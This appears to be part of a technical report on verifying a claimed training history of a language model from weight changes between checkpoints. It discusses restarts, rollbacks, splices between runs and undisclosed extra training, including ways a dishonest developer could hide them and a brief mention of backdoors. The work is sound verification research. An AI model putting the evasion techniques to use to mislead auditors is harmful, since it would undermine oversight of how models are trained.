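Marin, an open lab that publishes its code, data and training logs, changed nearly every setting while training its 8-billion-parameter model. The developers decided on most of these changes during the run.

During the first 2.7 trillion tokens, Marin's learning rate repeatedly dropped and returned to its peak. It fell for 1,000 of every 10,000 steps up to step 200,000, and for 2,000 of every 20,000 afterwards. Marin kept permanent checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, so each segment contained the same share of low-rate steps and the series of weight changes should look level. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the same honestly reported run would show a dip in every tenth segment up to step 200,000.

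At about 2.77 trillion tokens, the developers tripled the batch from about 4 million to 12 million tokens and raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0017, a factor of roughly the square root of three. On the random-walk estimate, the weight change over 20,000 steps would rise by 70%. The change over a fixed number of tokens would hardly differ, because the higher learning rate and the smaller number of steps cancel out. A Verifier who divides by $q_i$ would see little difference in either case. However, Marin's own account gives the batch increase as 50% in the summary and as a tripling in the detailed section. The developers also warn that the account may contain small errors because they wrote it after the run. The logged number of tokens per step would show which figure is correct.

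The largest jump from ordinary training probably came at about 4.8 trillion tokens. Over the preceding 79,500 steps, the developers had lowered the learning rate from 0.0017 to 0.00017. They then decided to keep training, and returned the rate to its peak within 2,000 steps while switching to new data. If a checkpoint falls at the end of the decline, the weights should change about four times as much in the next 20,000-step segment as in the one before it. The learning-rate schedule alone can explain this increase, and the developers did not reset the optimizer at this or any other transition.

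### Restarts in OLMo 2

Large training runs often stop and restart, usually because hardware fails or other users need it. If the program restores the full training state, the weights then change as they would have without the interruption.

A well-documented case from October 2026 involves OLMo 2, a model developed by the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-weight model, with a small part of the text replaced. The run took five launches, four of which resumed from its own checkpoints. Each time it resumed, the position in the data and the random number generator's state were restored, and the saved checkpoints form one continuous run. Before each launch, the researchers checked the hashes of the configuration, the software image and the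 starting files. With such records, a Verifier could dismiss a restart as the cause of an anomaly without relying on anyone's word.

AI2's original run of the same stage looks more suspicious because its checkpoints carry one run name from step 1,000 to step 19,000 and another from step 20,000 to step 23,852. One would expect such a change if somebody had joined two different runs. Banaei and colleagues compared the stored configurations and found that they differ only in the run name, the output folder and the tracking name. A Verifier would still want to see a normal weight change between steps 19,000 and 20,000, since two unrelated runs can share a configuration.

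The start of this stage can also mislead a checker. The program loaded the weights and optimizer state from step 1,907,359 of the previous stage but reset its step counter and data position to zero. The checkpoint labels therefore suggest a fresh start, although training continued. A checker can see the connection in the weights, because the checkpoint at step 1,000 should be close to the one from step 1,907,359 and far from any random starting point.

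The learning rate then fell linearly to zero. On the random-walk estimate, this alone makes the weight change of the last segment, which is only 852 steps long, about fifty times smaller than that of the first. The rate was exactly zero for the last 11 updates, so any checkpoints saved between them would be identical. The Verifier should leave out segments between such checkpoints, because dividing their weight change by the learning rate would divide zero by zero.

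Configuration files can also be wrong without intent to deceive. The file for this stage sets the strength of the z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the model's output scores from growing too large, to 0.00001. The training program used its default of 0.0001 instead. A Verifier who relied on the file would be wrong by a factor of ten about a setting that affects every step.

### Restarts that lose the optimizer state

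If a program resumes with the weights but without Adam's running averages, the effect depends on whether the step counter is also reset. Adam normally uses the counter to correct for its averages starting at zero. If the developer resets both the averages and the counter, the first few steps are too large, but this adds only about 1% to the weight change of a noisy segment of 1,000 steps.

If the averages start from zero and the counter keeps its old value, Adam skips the correction. Its estimate of the typical gradient is then too small for a while, and Adam divides by this estimate, so its steps are too large. How long this lasts depends on $\beta_2$, which sets how slowly old squared gradients fade. At the common value of 0.999, the weight change over 1,000 steps can more than double in the random-walk model. At 0.95, which Banaei and colleagues used for OLMo 2, it increases by a few percent.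 A doubled weight change after a restart may therefore be innocent, but only with certain settings, and the Verifier can test this explanation by repeating a few hundred steps.

Developers often raise the learning rate gradually after losing the optimizer state, to protect the model from these early steps. The series then dips, as in segment 8 of the invented example.

### Loss spikes, rollbacks and abandoned branches

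A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss that usually subsides within a few steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which have little effect on the model, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores to near chance.

Loss spikes involve unusual movements of the weights. In the log of Marin's 32-billion-weight model, unusually large updates always came before them. But a single large step is hard to detect from the weight change over a long segment, because in a random walk, a step ten times the normal size adds only about 5% to the change over 1,000 steps.

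Some developers skip the update when they detect a spike. The training program for *OPEN-1B* (2026) skipped five steps whenever the gradient was too large, which happened at steps 1,782 and 43,737. Five missing steps out of 1,000 shorten a random walk by about a quarter of a percent, far too little for any sensible limit to detect. Skipping matters more for the claimed data order. The Ling developers put the text from skipped updates back into later batches at random, so an accurate transcript has to record where that text was used.

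In a rollback, the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains from there again. The series looks normal if it includes only checkpoints from the surviving branch. Suppose the run reached step 11,000, went back to step 10,000 and reached step 11,000 again. If the series also includes the discarded checkpoint, the two versions of step 11,000 will be about 41% farther apart than the ends of a normal 1,000-step segment, since each has moved away from step 10,000 in its own direction. The Verifier can confirm a rollback by checking that the distance from step 10,000 to each version is normal, as it should be.

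Developers roll back training often enough that a run's full log can look much worse than the part of the run that produced the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that 69% of the spike episodes in the first phase of its largest model's pretraining, and 35% of those in the second, occurred on branches that the developers later discarded. The loss curve in its predecessor, *K2-V2* (2025), leaves out the discarded stretches. A smooth published curve is therefore weak evidence that training rarely went wrong, and the Verifier should ask for the unedited log.

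Developers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint for reasons other than a spike. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model whose developers found, after 3,009 steps, that the last checkpoint was corrupted. They started the next stage from step 2,909, so a hundred step numbers appear in both logs. The 8-billion-weight Marin model has a similar overlap. According to the public log *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")*, its final run began from a slightly earlier checkpoint because a developer had made a mistake in the previous attempt.

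### The repairs to Marin 32B

The training of Marin's larger model included most of these events. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) gives a short account, and the lab's retrospective gives the step numbers. The run started on rented chips that other users could reclaim at short notice. At step 18,500, Marin lost a quarter of them and reduced the batch from 8,192 to 7,680 text sequences. It restored the old size at step 21,010, when it moved to other hardware. This 6% change in batch size should not be visible in the weights.

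Persistent loss spikes began at around step 70,000. The developers limited the size of gradients and updates, but this didn't work, and by step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable. They then tried two separate repairs from the step-80,000 checkpoint: rebuilding the optimizer's state from earlier records, and replacing AdamW with Muon. They discarded both attempts after a few thousand steps.

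The repair that worked changed the model itself. The developers added QK-Norm, which rescales certain values inside the attention layers, kept the rest of the step-80,000 weights, and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The Verifier can compare only the matrices that exist in both checkpoints, which excludes any weights the repair added. The attention matrices probably moved more than usual because they had to adapt to QK-Norm, while the slow warm-up limited movement in the others. A layer-by-layer comparison would show whether the change is concentrated in the attention matrices, as this explanation predicts.

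The loss rose at the switch and recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps at this batch size. If checkpoints were 40,000 steps apart, as SmolLM3's are, the rise and recovery would take up less than a hundredth of one segment.

The developers ran a final stage, called Bison, from step 160,000 to step 192,000. They found that its training data included test questions and had been badly shuffled, so they returned to step 160,000 and trained a replacement, Mantis, also to step 192,000. Bison and Mantis therefore share an ancestor and have the same step numbers. A release script could mix up their checkpoints by mistake, and the resulting jump would look like an attempt to join two runs. The Verifier can sort the checkpoints by measuring the distances between them, which should be smaller within a branch than between branches.

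### Merged models and new stages

AI2 ran the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B three times, each time with the data in a different order. Banaei and colleagues report that the weights on the model's main release page differ from all three final checkpoints, but they don't give a reason. AI2 calls these runs "ingredients", which suggests that it may have averaged them. Anyone can test this by averaging the three final checkpoints and subtracting the result from the released weights. If AI2 averaged them equally, only rounding error should remain. AI2 may also have used an unequal average, and testing for that would require it to disclose the proportions.

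Context extension trains a model to handle longer texts, usually in a separate stage near the end of pretraining. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes extending two models, of 8 and 70 billion weights, to texts of 65,536 tokens. This stage also changed the rotary settings, which are fixed numbers used to encode each token's position. Because these settings are not trained weights, changing them adds nothing to the measured distance, and the change shows only in the configuration file. The weights do change afterwards, as the model adapts to the new settings. Marin changed the rotary settings of its 8-billion-weight model partway through training, after discovering that they were those of an older model. The loss spiked briefly after the change.

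Reinforcement learning moves the weights much less than pretraining does, so the Verifier should start a new series with its own baseline when a new post-training stage begins. The Verifier should also check separately that the first checkpoint of the new stage descends from the last checkpoint of the old one.

### Validation loss as a second check

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. Choi and colleagues have the Verifier calculate it for every checkpoint and flag a segment if the loss rises or falls abruptly. They recommend using the same texts every time, so that differences between texts aren't mistaken for changes in the model. The Verifier needs only the checkpoints and the held-out text, so it doesn't have to trust the Prover's log.

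Training loss is a poor substitute for held-out loss because it changes with the data. In the *OPEN-1B* run, average training loss rose from 2.56 at 150 billion tokens to 2.66 at 250 billion, while the loss on a fixed set of held-out text fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The developers attribute the rise to the uneven mixture of training data. The training loss of Marin's Bison run shifted near step 190,000 and never returned to its old level, although the mixture was supposed to be constant and validation loss stayed steady. Its developers concluded that poor shuffling had put similar texts next to each other.

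Validation loss can also jump in an honest run whose weights move normally. When Marin first lowered the learning rate of its 8-billion-weight model for an extended period, it also switched to higher-quality data, and the loss on a standard set of English web text rose sharply. The developers suspect the new data were formatted differently from the test set, but did not investigate. During a similar stage later in the run, the loss on the same set fell. In another case, the loss rose on test texts that always ended with a space, unlike the training texts. A Verifier should therefore use several validation sets, at least one of them drawn from the declared training data, and take a jump seriously if it appears in most of them.

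The opposite disagreement, a large weight change with smooth validation loss, is harder to interpret. It may come from a higher learning rate, a reordering of the model's hidden units or a restart with oversized steps. The Prover may also have replaced one good model with another, since two models trained on similar text can have nearly the same loss but very different weights. Smooth validation loss should not be a reason to dismiss a flag from the weight changes, because it can be faked. Choi and colleagues showed this with GPT-2 by inventing checkpoints between the fifth and the last, each a weighted average of the two, with weightings chosen so that the validation loss followed the honest curve exactly.

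Validation loss is also of little use for finding past spikes. *BioMatrix* (2026) compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike in two models and found almost the same validation loss. In Marin's 32-billion-weight run, however, the loss did not return to its previous level after one bad spike. A lasting rise in validation loss and a large weight change in the same segment could therefore come from such a spike or from a switch to a different model. If the training log has no spike at that point, the Verifier has good reason to retrain the segment.

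## Detecting a splice between two runs

A splice between two separately started runs should be the easiest false history to detect from the weight changes. Networks trained from different random starting weights end up far apart even if they perform equally well, so the weights jump at the splice. The jump is smaller if the two runs are related, and if they are closely related it can be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

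### Why separate runs end far apart

The distance between two checkpoints $A$ and $B$ depends on their norms and on the angle between them. If both have norm $R$ and the cosine of the angle is $c$, then

$$\lVert A - B \rVert_2 = R\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

The distance is zero when the two point in the same direction (a cosine of 1) and about $1.41R$ when they are perpendicular (a cosine of 0). Random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For two random vectors with as many entries as GPT-2 has weights, the cosine is typically about 0.0001.

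One might expect training on the same text to bring two models together, but it mostly doesn't, partly because of permutation symmetry. A simple feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $M_2$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each hidden unit, and multiplies the result by a matrix $M_1$. If $F$ is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, then

$$M_1 F^\top \sigma(F M_2 x) = M_1 \sigma(M_2 x)$$

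Reordering a layer's hidden units moves their weights to different places in the file, but the layer computes the same function. GPT-2 has 12 such layers with 3,072 hidden units each, and the number of possible orders for a single layer has more than 9,000 digits.

As Choi and colleagues point out, reordering the units of the starting weights and training on the same data gives the same final model, with its units in the new order. Random initialization makes every order equally likely, so a separate run is no more likely to end up with the first run's order than with any other. Unit 17 in one model may play the same role as unit 2,940 in the other, so subtracting one unit 17 from the other shows little similarity.

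There are exceptions. A model with a single linear layer ends near the same solution from any start, and some degenerate datasets drive all the weights to zero. Choi and colleagues do not determine which conditions guarantee that the reordered copies of a model lie far apart, but for a particular model the Verifier can reorder the units and measure the distance between the copies.

Measurements on language models mostly agree with this. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.0004 between two finished billion-weight models with different pretraining seeds (the seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices), which puts the models 1.41 norms apart. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found somewhat higher cosines between models from different developers: 0.089 for LLaMA-2 7B and OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 for LLaMA-3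 8B and Mistral 7B. Some of this similarity may come from weights that start at the same value in every model, such as normalization scaling factors. Two models of equal norm with a cosine of 0.158 are still 1.30 norms apart.

Hidden-unit order is only one of the symmetries. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list several more, including the order of attention heads and rotations of the coordinates in which the model represents text internally. They aligned both models of a pair to a common arrangement, then measured the loss along the straight line between them. For language models with 160 million weights, the loss hardly rose along the line, whereas it can rise sharply between unaligned models, forming a loss barrier. Much of the apparent difference between independent models is therefore a difference in arrangement.

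A Prover who rearranged the second run's weights to resemble the first's would presumably reduce the jump at the splice, but it is unclear whether this could reduce it enough to make the splice harder to detect. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports no straight path of low loss between the weights of fully reinitialized models on three large text datasets, despite trying many orders of the attention heads. However, this result concerns loss and not the distance between the weights.

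### The GPT-2 splice of 2023

The random-walk model gives a rough estimate of the jump in the GPT-2 run. With the run's actual learning-rate schedule, a decay strength of 0.1 and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 (both common choices), the weight norm at step 9,000 is about 450. An independent run at step 10,000 has about the same norm, so it lies roughly 636 away. Without a splice, the weights would move about 126 between those steps. The jump is therefore about five times the normal size. With the scatter of the invented series, it would score above 50, against a limit of 3.3.

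Choi and colleagues simulated this splice by switching from one GPT-2 run to a second after the ninth checkpoint. The weight change jumped at the join, as Jia and colleagues had predicted in 2021. The checkpoints after the join also showed no lasting memorization of the data listed before it, a second sign of the splice that can be checked only with some of the claimed training data.

The experiment shows that a splice can produce a jump in the weights, but not how reliably a Verifier would detect one. Choi and colleagues tested a single model size and one join between separate runs. They did not test larger models or runs that shared a start or part of their training, and they did not estimate how often a given limit would miss a splice or flag an honest run. They also did not vary the spacing of the checkpoints, although very long segments can hide the jump.

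Comparing every pair of checkpoints helps detect a splice if the checkpoints are moderately spaced. In an honest run, the cosine similarity between two checkpoints declines gradually as the number of steps between them grows. After a splice between independent runs, the similarity is close to zero between every checkpoint before the join and every checkpoint after it, including the two on either side of it.

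Anyone could now repeat the test on a larger scale. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new training runs for each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Joining each run to every other run of the same size at every possible checkpoint would give almost 69,000 artificial splices, enough to measure detection rates at different stages of training. However, the release includes no models above 410 million weights. It also has no pairs of runs with the same starting weights but different batches, because each new seed changes both.

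PolyPythias also shows why the Verifier should subtract the weights and not just compare summary statistics. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics such as the weight norm to sort each run's checkpoints into phases. Apart from two unstable runs of the largest model, runs of the same size mostly changed phase at about the same steps. A Prover could therefore switch seeds without changing these statistics much.

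The models' answers are not much better evidence. Different seeds of the same PolyPythias model agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, so a splice might change many individual answers without changing accuracy. But Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds become more alike again in their predictions late in training. A Verifier can therefore expect the outputs of larger models to provide less evidence of a change of seed.

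### Splices between related runs

The second run may share its starting weights, or part of its training, with the first. The estimates below use the same random-walk model. In each case, the Prover follows the checkpoint at step 9,000 with one from elsewhere, which it labels step 10,000.

| Source of the next checkpoint | Estimated weight change | Compared with an honest segment |
|---|---|---|
| The same run at step 10,000 (honest) | 126 | 1.0 |
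| An independent run at step 10,000 | 636 | 5.1 |
| A run with the same start but a different data order, at step 10,000 | 603 | 4.8 |
| A branch that split off at step 8,000, at step 10,000 | 239 | 1.9 |
| The same run at step 11,000 | 165 | 1.3 |

Sharing the same starting weights makes little difference by the middle of the run, because weight decay has shrunk them and gradient noise outweighs what is left. The model predicts a cosine of about 0.1 between two such runs at step 9,000. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports a run that apparently used the same seed as the first base model and ended at a cosine of 0.110 with it, still 1.33 norms apart. The close match to the prediction may be a coincidence, since the models and the lengths of the runs differ. In a separate check, runs with the same seed, code, settings and starting weights differed by a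 few millionths of the weight norm after one step. Since such differences can grow, even an attempt to duplicate a run may produce a visible splice.

A splice is much harder to detect early in training because the two runs share a starting point. If the Prover splices the first checkpoint of one run to the second checkpoint of the other, the estimated weight change is 183, only 14% above the 161 for an honest run. The true excess may be even smaller, because both runs are probably moving in similar directions at this stage.

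Two branches of one run share their history up to the split, so only the later steps separate them. In the random-walk model, the distance across the join equals that of a single honest segment whose length is the total number of steps both branches have taken since the split. In the table's example, the first branch has run for 1,000 steps since the split and the second for 2,000, so the Verifier measures the movement expected from 3,000 steps where the transcript claims 1,000. Marin's Bison and Mantis stages, which both began at step 160,000, would be such a pair.

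A later split makes a smaller jump. If the branches separated only 100 steps before the join, the weight change would be about 10% above normal, right at the limit of 3.3 in the invented series. If they separated at the last checkpoint before the join, there is no jump, because the next checkpoint does descend from that one. In that case, only the data claimed for the segment can be false.

In the hardest case, the Prover skips part of a run and then returns to the same run later. In the last row of the table, for example, the segment contains 2,000 steps, but the Prover declares 1,000. The estimated excess is 31%, and real steps partly cancel, which reduces it. However, every later checkpoint is then 1,000 steps further along the learning-rate schedule than its label indicates. In the GPT-2 run, the next few weight changes would be almost a fifth too small after adjustment for the declared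 rate. To hide this, the Prover would also have to misreport the schedule.

Measuring loss can help separate these cases. The Verifier averages the checkpoints on either side of a suspicious join and computes the average's validation loss. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), models that branch from a common early checkpoint can be joined by a straight line of low loss, while independent models usually need their units rearranged first. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the underlying experiment with an image classifier. Several copies were trained on the same data, in the same order up to a chosen point and in different orders after it. The later the copies diverged, the lower the loss on the lines between the finished copies, and the rise in loss between them disappeared after they had shared only a small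 part of their training.

A high loss at the midpoint between two checkpoints' weights is evidence that the checkpoints share little or no training. A low loss doesn't show that the segment between them is honest, because an honest continuation, a branch and a return to the same run should all produce one. Very early checkpoints may cause false alarms, because an honest run may still be moving between regions that no low-loss line connects.

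### Splices spread over several segments

A Prover can also spread the movement from one run to another over several segments, so that no single weight change stands out. The invented GPT-2 checkpoints that followed the honest validation loss are an example. Choi and colleagues also tried this on Pythia 1B, between its 67th and 80th checkpoints. In both cases, a memorization test on 1% of the data exposed the false checkpoints, which did not fit the data the Prover claimed to have just trained on.

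The endpoints in the GPT-2 experiment probably came from the same run, because averages of independent models would normally have a much higher loss. The result is therefore weak evidence about spreading out a splice between independent runs, which should be harder to hide. The sizes of the smaller changes must add up to at least the distance between the endpoints, by the triangle inequality.

In the random-walk model, the last checkpoint of an independent GPT-2 run is about 623 from the first run's checkpoint at step 9,000. The nine honest segments between those steps have a combined length of about 570, so false segments would need to be only 9% longer on average to cover that distance. A Verifier who compares only neighbouring checkpoints might well miss the difference. But honest segments point in unrelated directions, so the model ends only about 217 from where it started, while the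 false series ends nearly three times as far away. The Verifier can detect the splice by also measuring distances across many segments and checking the angles between successive segments.

Averaging two independent models also reduces the weight norm. The midpoint between two perpendicular checkpoints of norm $R$ has a norm of only $0.71R$. A dip of this size in the middle of a run, without a matching change in the training settings, would be suspicious even if every weight change were normal. For close branches of one run, both the distance and the dip would be small, so the Verifier has to depend on the training data.

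### Tests of common descent

Several recent methods try to determine from the weights alone whether one model derives from another. People usually use them to check whether someone has passed off a copy of an open model as their own. For a suspected splice, the Verifier would apply them to the checkpoints on either side of the join and look for signs that the later one does not derive from the earlier one.

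Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models began from independent random weights. Their basic method uses permutation symmetry. If the models are independent, reordering the hidden units of one should not, on average, change its similarity to the other. If they share a starting point, the original order matches best. Comparing the actual similarity with that of many reordered copies gives an exact p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this closely. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. They still worked for Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2.

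Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints of an honest run should therefore give an extremely small p-value. A large one would suggest a splice between independent runs, or software that has reordered the units (Zhu and colleagues have a second test that tolerates reordering, but its p-values are not exact). A small p-value shows only that the checkpoints descend from the same starting weights. Two runs that share starting weights count as dependent even if they trained on entirely different data, so the test can't distinguish a splice between them from a continuation of one run.

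Thakur and Khoury's method deals with reordering more directly. In a transformer, each block adds a correction to its input. Their method multiplies the block's output matrix by its input matrix, which cancels any reordering of the hidden units between them:

$$(W_{\text{out}}F^\top)(F\,W_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$$

Training gives these products a similar component along the identity matrix in all models, related or not. The method subtracts this component, leaving a centered residual signature. The lineage score is the average cosine between the two models' signatures. It is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for independent ones.

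On small GPT-2-style models of about 30 million weights, a further pass through the training data left the score at 0.980, while independent models scored at most 0.004. Among public models, LLaMA-2 7B scored 0.995 with its chat version and at most 0.0004 with seven independently trained models. It scored only 0.336 with CodeLlama, which went through extensive further pretraining. The small-model benchmark has just eight independent starting points, so the clean separation is weaker evidence than it would be if all the pairs were independent.

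Given these results, the score would probably detect a splice between independent runs. It would also help rule out a false alarm caused by software reordering the hidden units between two checkpoints. Reordering and switching to an independent model both produce a huge weight change, so distance alone can't distinguish them, but the score stays high after a reordering and is near zero after a switch.

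The score is unlikely to distinguish a splice between related runs from an honest continuation, because Thakur and Khoury call two checkpoints related if they have a common ancestor, and two branches of one run do. The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which checkpoint came first. It does fall with further training, so a splice between distant branches might score noticeably lower than neighbouring pairs. But Thakur and Khoury did not test successive checkpoints of one run or separate runs from the same starting weights, so the normal variation is unknown. Runs that share only their starting weights might even look unrelated. If their weight matrices have a cosine of about 0.11, as in the billion-weight example, the cosine between products of two such matrices would be only about 0.01.

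Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, try to draw finer distinctions between models. One of their measures correlates how the norms of the weight matrices vary across layers in two models. On more than 110 pairs of open models, it helped to distinguish independent models from different sizes in one series and from models derived from a common base. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds probably have almost the same pattern of norms, so a splice between them could look like a close relationship on this measure. A second measure compares the main directions of the weight matrices, and Chen and colleagues report that it detects differences in post-training data and methods among models with a common base. It looks more promising for splices between related runs, but models that share a base differ in ways that two branches of one pretraining run may not.

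All three methods also assume an adversary who has copied a model and wants the copy to look unrelated, whereas a Prover who submits a splice wants two unrelated checkpoints to look like parent and child. The robustness tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Thakur and Khoury concern attempts to hide a relationship. A high score therefore deserves less trust than a low one until somebody has tested how easily a Prover can fake it.

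## Detecting undisclosed training inside a claimed run

A Prover can give a false history by submitting genuine checkpoints from a single run, in the right order, and leaving out some of the training that produced them. Each checkpoint still descends from the one before it, so tests for splices won't detect the omission. But the extra training usually moves the weights farther than the declared training would have, and the Verifier can look for this in the weight-change series.

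### Where the extra training took place

Undisclosed training is any training that shaped the final weights but is missing from the transcript. If it happened before the first checkpoint, the weight-change series doesn't show it, because no segment covers that period. The Verifier then has to test the starting weights. If the first checkpoint comes from step 1,000, for example, the Verifier should also ask for the weights at step 0, so it can measure the first 1,000 steps as a segment.

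If the Prover added training to a single segment, that segment's weight change should be too large compared with those of its neighbours. The flagging procedure described earlier is meant for this case.

If the Prover added training evenly to every segment, the Verifier can't rely on comparing neighbouring segments and must know how large the weight changes should have been. Theory can't predict this precisely enough. In the random-walk model, 50% more steps throughout the GPT-2 run would raise every weight change by about 22%. But the OpenCoder measurements put the value expected from honest training, for a segment at the peak learning rate, between 108 and 142, a spread of about 31%. Retraining a few randomly chosen segments gives a much better baseline.

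Training after the last checkpoint is easy to detect if the Verifier can get the weights of the model that the Prover uses or sells. The protocol of Choi and colleagues starts by checking that the submitted series of checkpoints ends in those weights. Any difference needs an explanation, such as conversion to another number format. This comparison would reveal even a late stage of training that moved the weights by only a thousandth of their norm. If the Verifier can only send the model questions and read its answers, the series provides no evidence about training after the last checkpoint.

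### The data-addition experiments of 2023

Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment of the GPT-2 run: segment 1, 10 or 18. They added either 50% more text from OpenWebText, the source of the declared data, or 5% more from GitHub, which is mostly code. They used four random seeds and plotted the results beside those of honest training.

They report a suspicious spike in the weight changes at the altered segments. A memorization test on 1% of the declared data showed no difference, because the model had trained on the declared data and the Verifier has no copy of the added text to test. Retraining the altered segments exposed the additions.

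They repeated the experiment on Pythia 70M with a much smaller addition, 1/32 more text from the same source, in segment 1, 72 or 143. That is about 31 extra steps in a 1,000-step segment. Using five seeds, they report a visible spike for the middle segment but not for the first or last. Retraining again distinguished the altered segments from honest ones.

The experiments cover two small models with a few repeats. They show that added training can leave a visible mark, but they don't measure what share of additions a Verifier would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

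### Why the position matters

The learning-rate schedule makes the weights change much more in some honest segments than in others, which can make undisclosed training hard to see. The table gives random-walk estimates for the GPT-2 run if the Prover takes 50% more steps than declared in one segment.

| Altered segment | Honest weight change | With 50% more steps | Honest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
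| 1 | 61 | 75 | 161 |
| 10 | 126 | 154 | 144 and 107 |
| 18 | 22 | 27 | 25 |

Someone who looked only at the raw series would probably notice only the addition in segment 10, which rises above both its neighbours at a point where the honest series would be falling steadily. Segment 1 still has less than half the weight change of segment 2, because the learning rate is rising so fast. In segment 18, the increase is only about 5, on a plot that must reach 211 to fit the largest segment. Pythia 70M's learning rate also rises at the start and decays later, which may explain why the visible spike was in segment 72.

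Adjusting for the learning rate removes most of this problem, since the increase is then about 22% wherever it occurs. The ends of the run are still somewhat harder to judge, because the first and last segments have neighbours on only one side, and real weight changes are most likely to depart from the random-walk estimate early in training.

### How large an addition must be

Suppose the Prover runs a fraction $x$ of extra steps that resemble the declared ones. The weight change is then multiplied by a factor between

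$$\sqrt{1+x} \quad \text{and} \quad 1+x$$

The lower value applies if the steps point in unrelated directions, and the higher one if they all point in the same direction. The last column of the table uses the scatter of the invented 12-segment series, whose stricter limit was a score of 3.3.

| Extra steps | Factor | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 1.016–1.031 | 0.6–1.1 |
| 5% | 1.025–1.05 | 0.9–1.8 |
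| 50% | 1.22–1.50 | 7–15 |

Real steps partly cancel each other out, so the true factor may be slightly below the range. If distance grows as the number of steps to the power of 0.4, as it does in some open models, 50% more steps multiply the distance by about 1.18.

By this estimate, an addition of 50% is easy to detect, but an addition of 1/32 is too small to distinguish from the scatter between neighbouring segments. For the smaller addition to score 3.3, the scatter would have to be between about 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with nearly 3% in the invented series.

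Choi and colleagues could nevertheless see a spike from an addition of 1/32, probably because honest repeats of the same segment agree much more closely than neighbouring segments do. In their plots, the spread across seeds is sometimes too small to see. The random-walk model also predicts close agreement, because if $N$ weights move independently, the distance varies between repeats by a relative amount of about $1/\sqrt{2N}$, or 0.008% for 70 million weights. Real weights don't move independently, but even 5,000 independent directions would keep the variation near 1%. Neighbouring segments differ more than this because the learning rate, the text and the state of the model all change over the run.

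A Verifier with honest repeats of a segment can therefore detect much smaller additions than one who has only the submitted series. But making those repeats requires retraining the segment, and the Verifier can then compare the retrained weights directly with the submitted ones, which is more sensitive than comparing the two distances.

These estimates also assume that the Prover trains on the extra data in extra steps. Choi and colleagues note that a Prover could add the data to existing batches instead. The number of steps would then stay the same, and the formula would not apply.

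### Why unfamiliar data may show up more

The formula predicts that 5% more GitHub text would increase the weight change by only 2.5% to 5%. Choi and colleagues report a visible spike for this addition too, but do not explain it. A likely reason is that the extra steps did not resemble the declared ones.

Steps on unfamiliar data may point in similar directions because they teach the model similar things. Suppose 1,000 ordinary steps point in unrelated directions and cover a distance of about 31.6 step lengths. The Prover then adds 50 steps on program code, each with a component of half its length along one shared direction. These components add up to 25 step lengths, and the total distance grows by 29%, to about 40.8. Adding 50 unrelated steps would increase it by only 2.5%. If the shared component is a fifth of each step, the increase is about 7%. Both fractions are assumptions, but they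 show that modest agreement in direction can affect the distance more than the amount of data does.

The optimizer may strengthen the effect. If the added text produces larger gradients than usual, Adam's steps are too long until its running averages adjust to the larger gradients.

The weight changes are therefore probably most sensitive to undisclosed data that differ from the declared data. That would help a Verifier looking for cyberattack code in a run on ordinary web text, but much less if the declared data already contained a lot of code. A declared switch to a new kind of text could also produce a bump, so the Verifier should check the claimed data order before treating a bump as suspicious.

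### What the size of a change misses

Several kinds of false history can leave the weight-change series looking normal:

- Small additions may stay within ordinary variation. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. They therefore can't detect copyright violations or find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger.
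- Equal additions to every segment raise the whole series and leave its shape unchanged.
- Additions offset by omissions may leave the weight change normal. The Verifier then needs a test for data subtraction.
- Small edits to the weights can change a model's behaviour without moving it far enough to raise a flag.
- Misreported settings, such as a false learning rate or batch size, give the Verifier the wrong expectation for a segment.

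In each of these cases the Verifier has to look at something other than the size of the weight change, such as its direction, the data or the settings. The problem is most serious in post-training, where even a whole stage may change the weights very little.

### How far post-training moves the weights

In *GRRR* (September 2026), Qi, Tang and Zhu measured 12 series of post-training checkpoints from models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. In the common sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the total weight change. The reinforcement-learning step was 0.004 to 0.17 times as large as the total.

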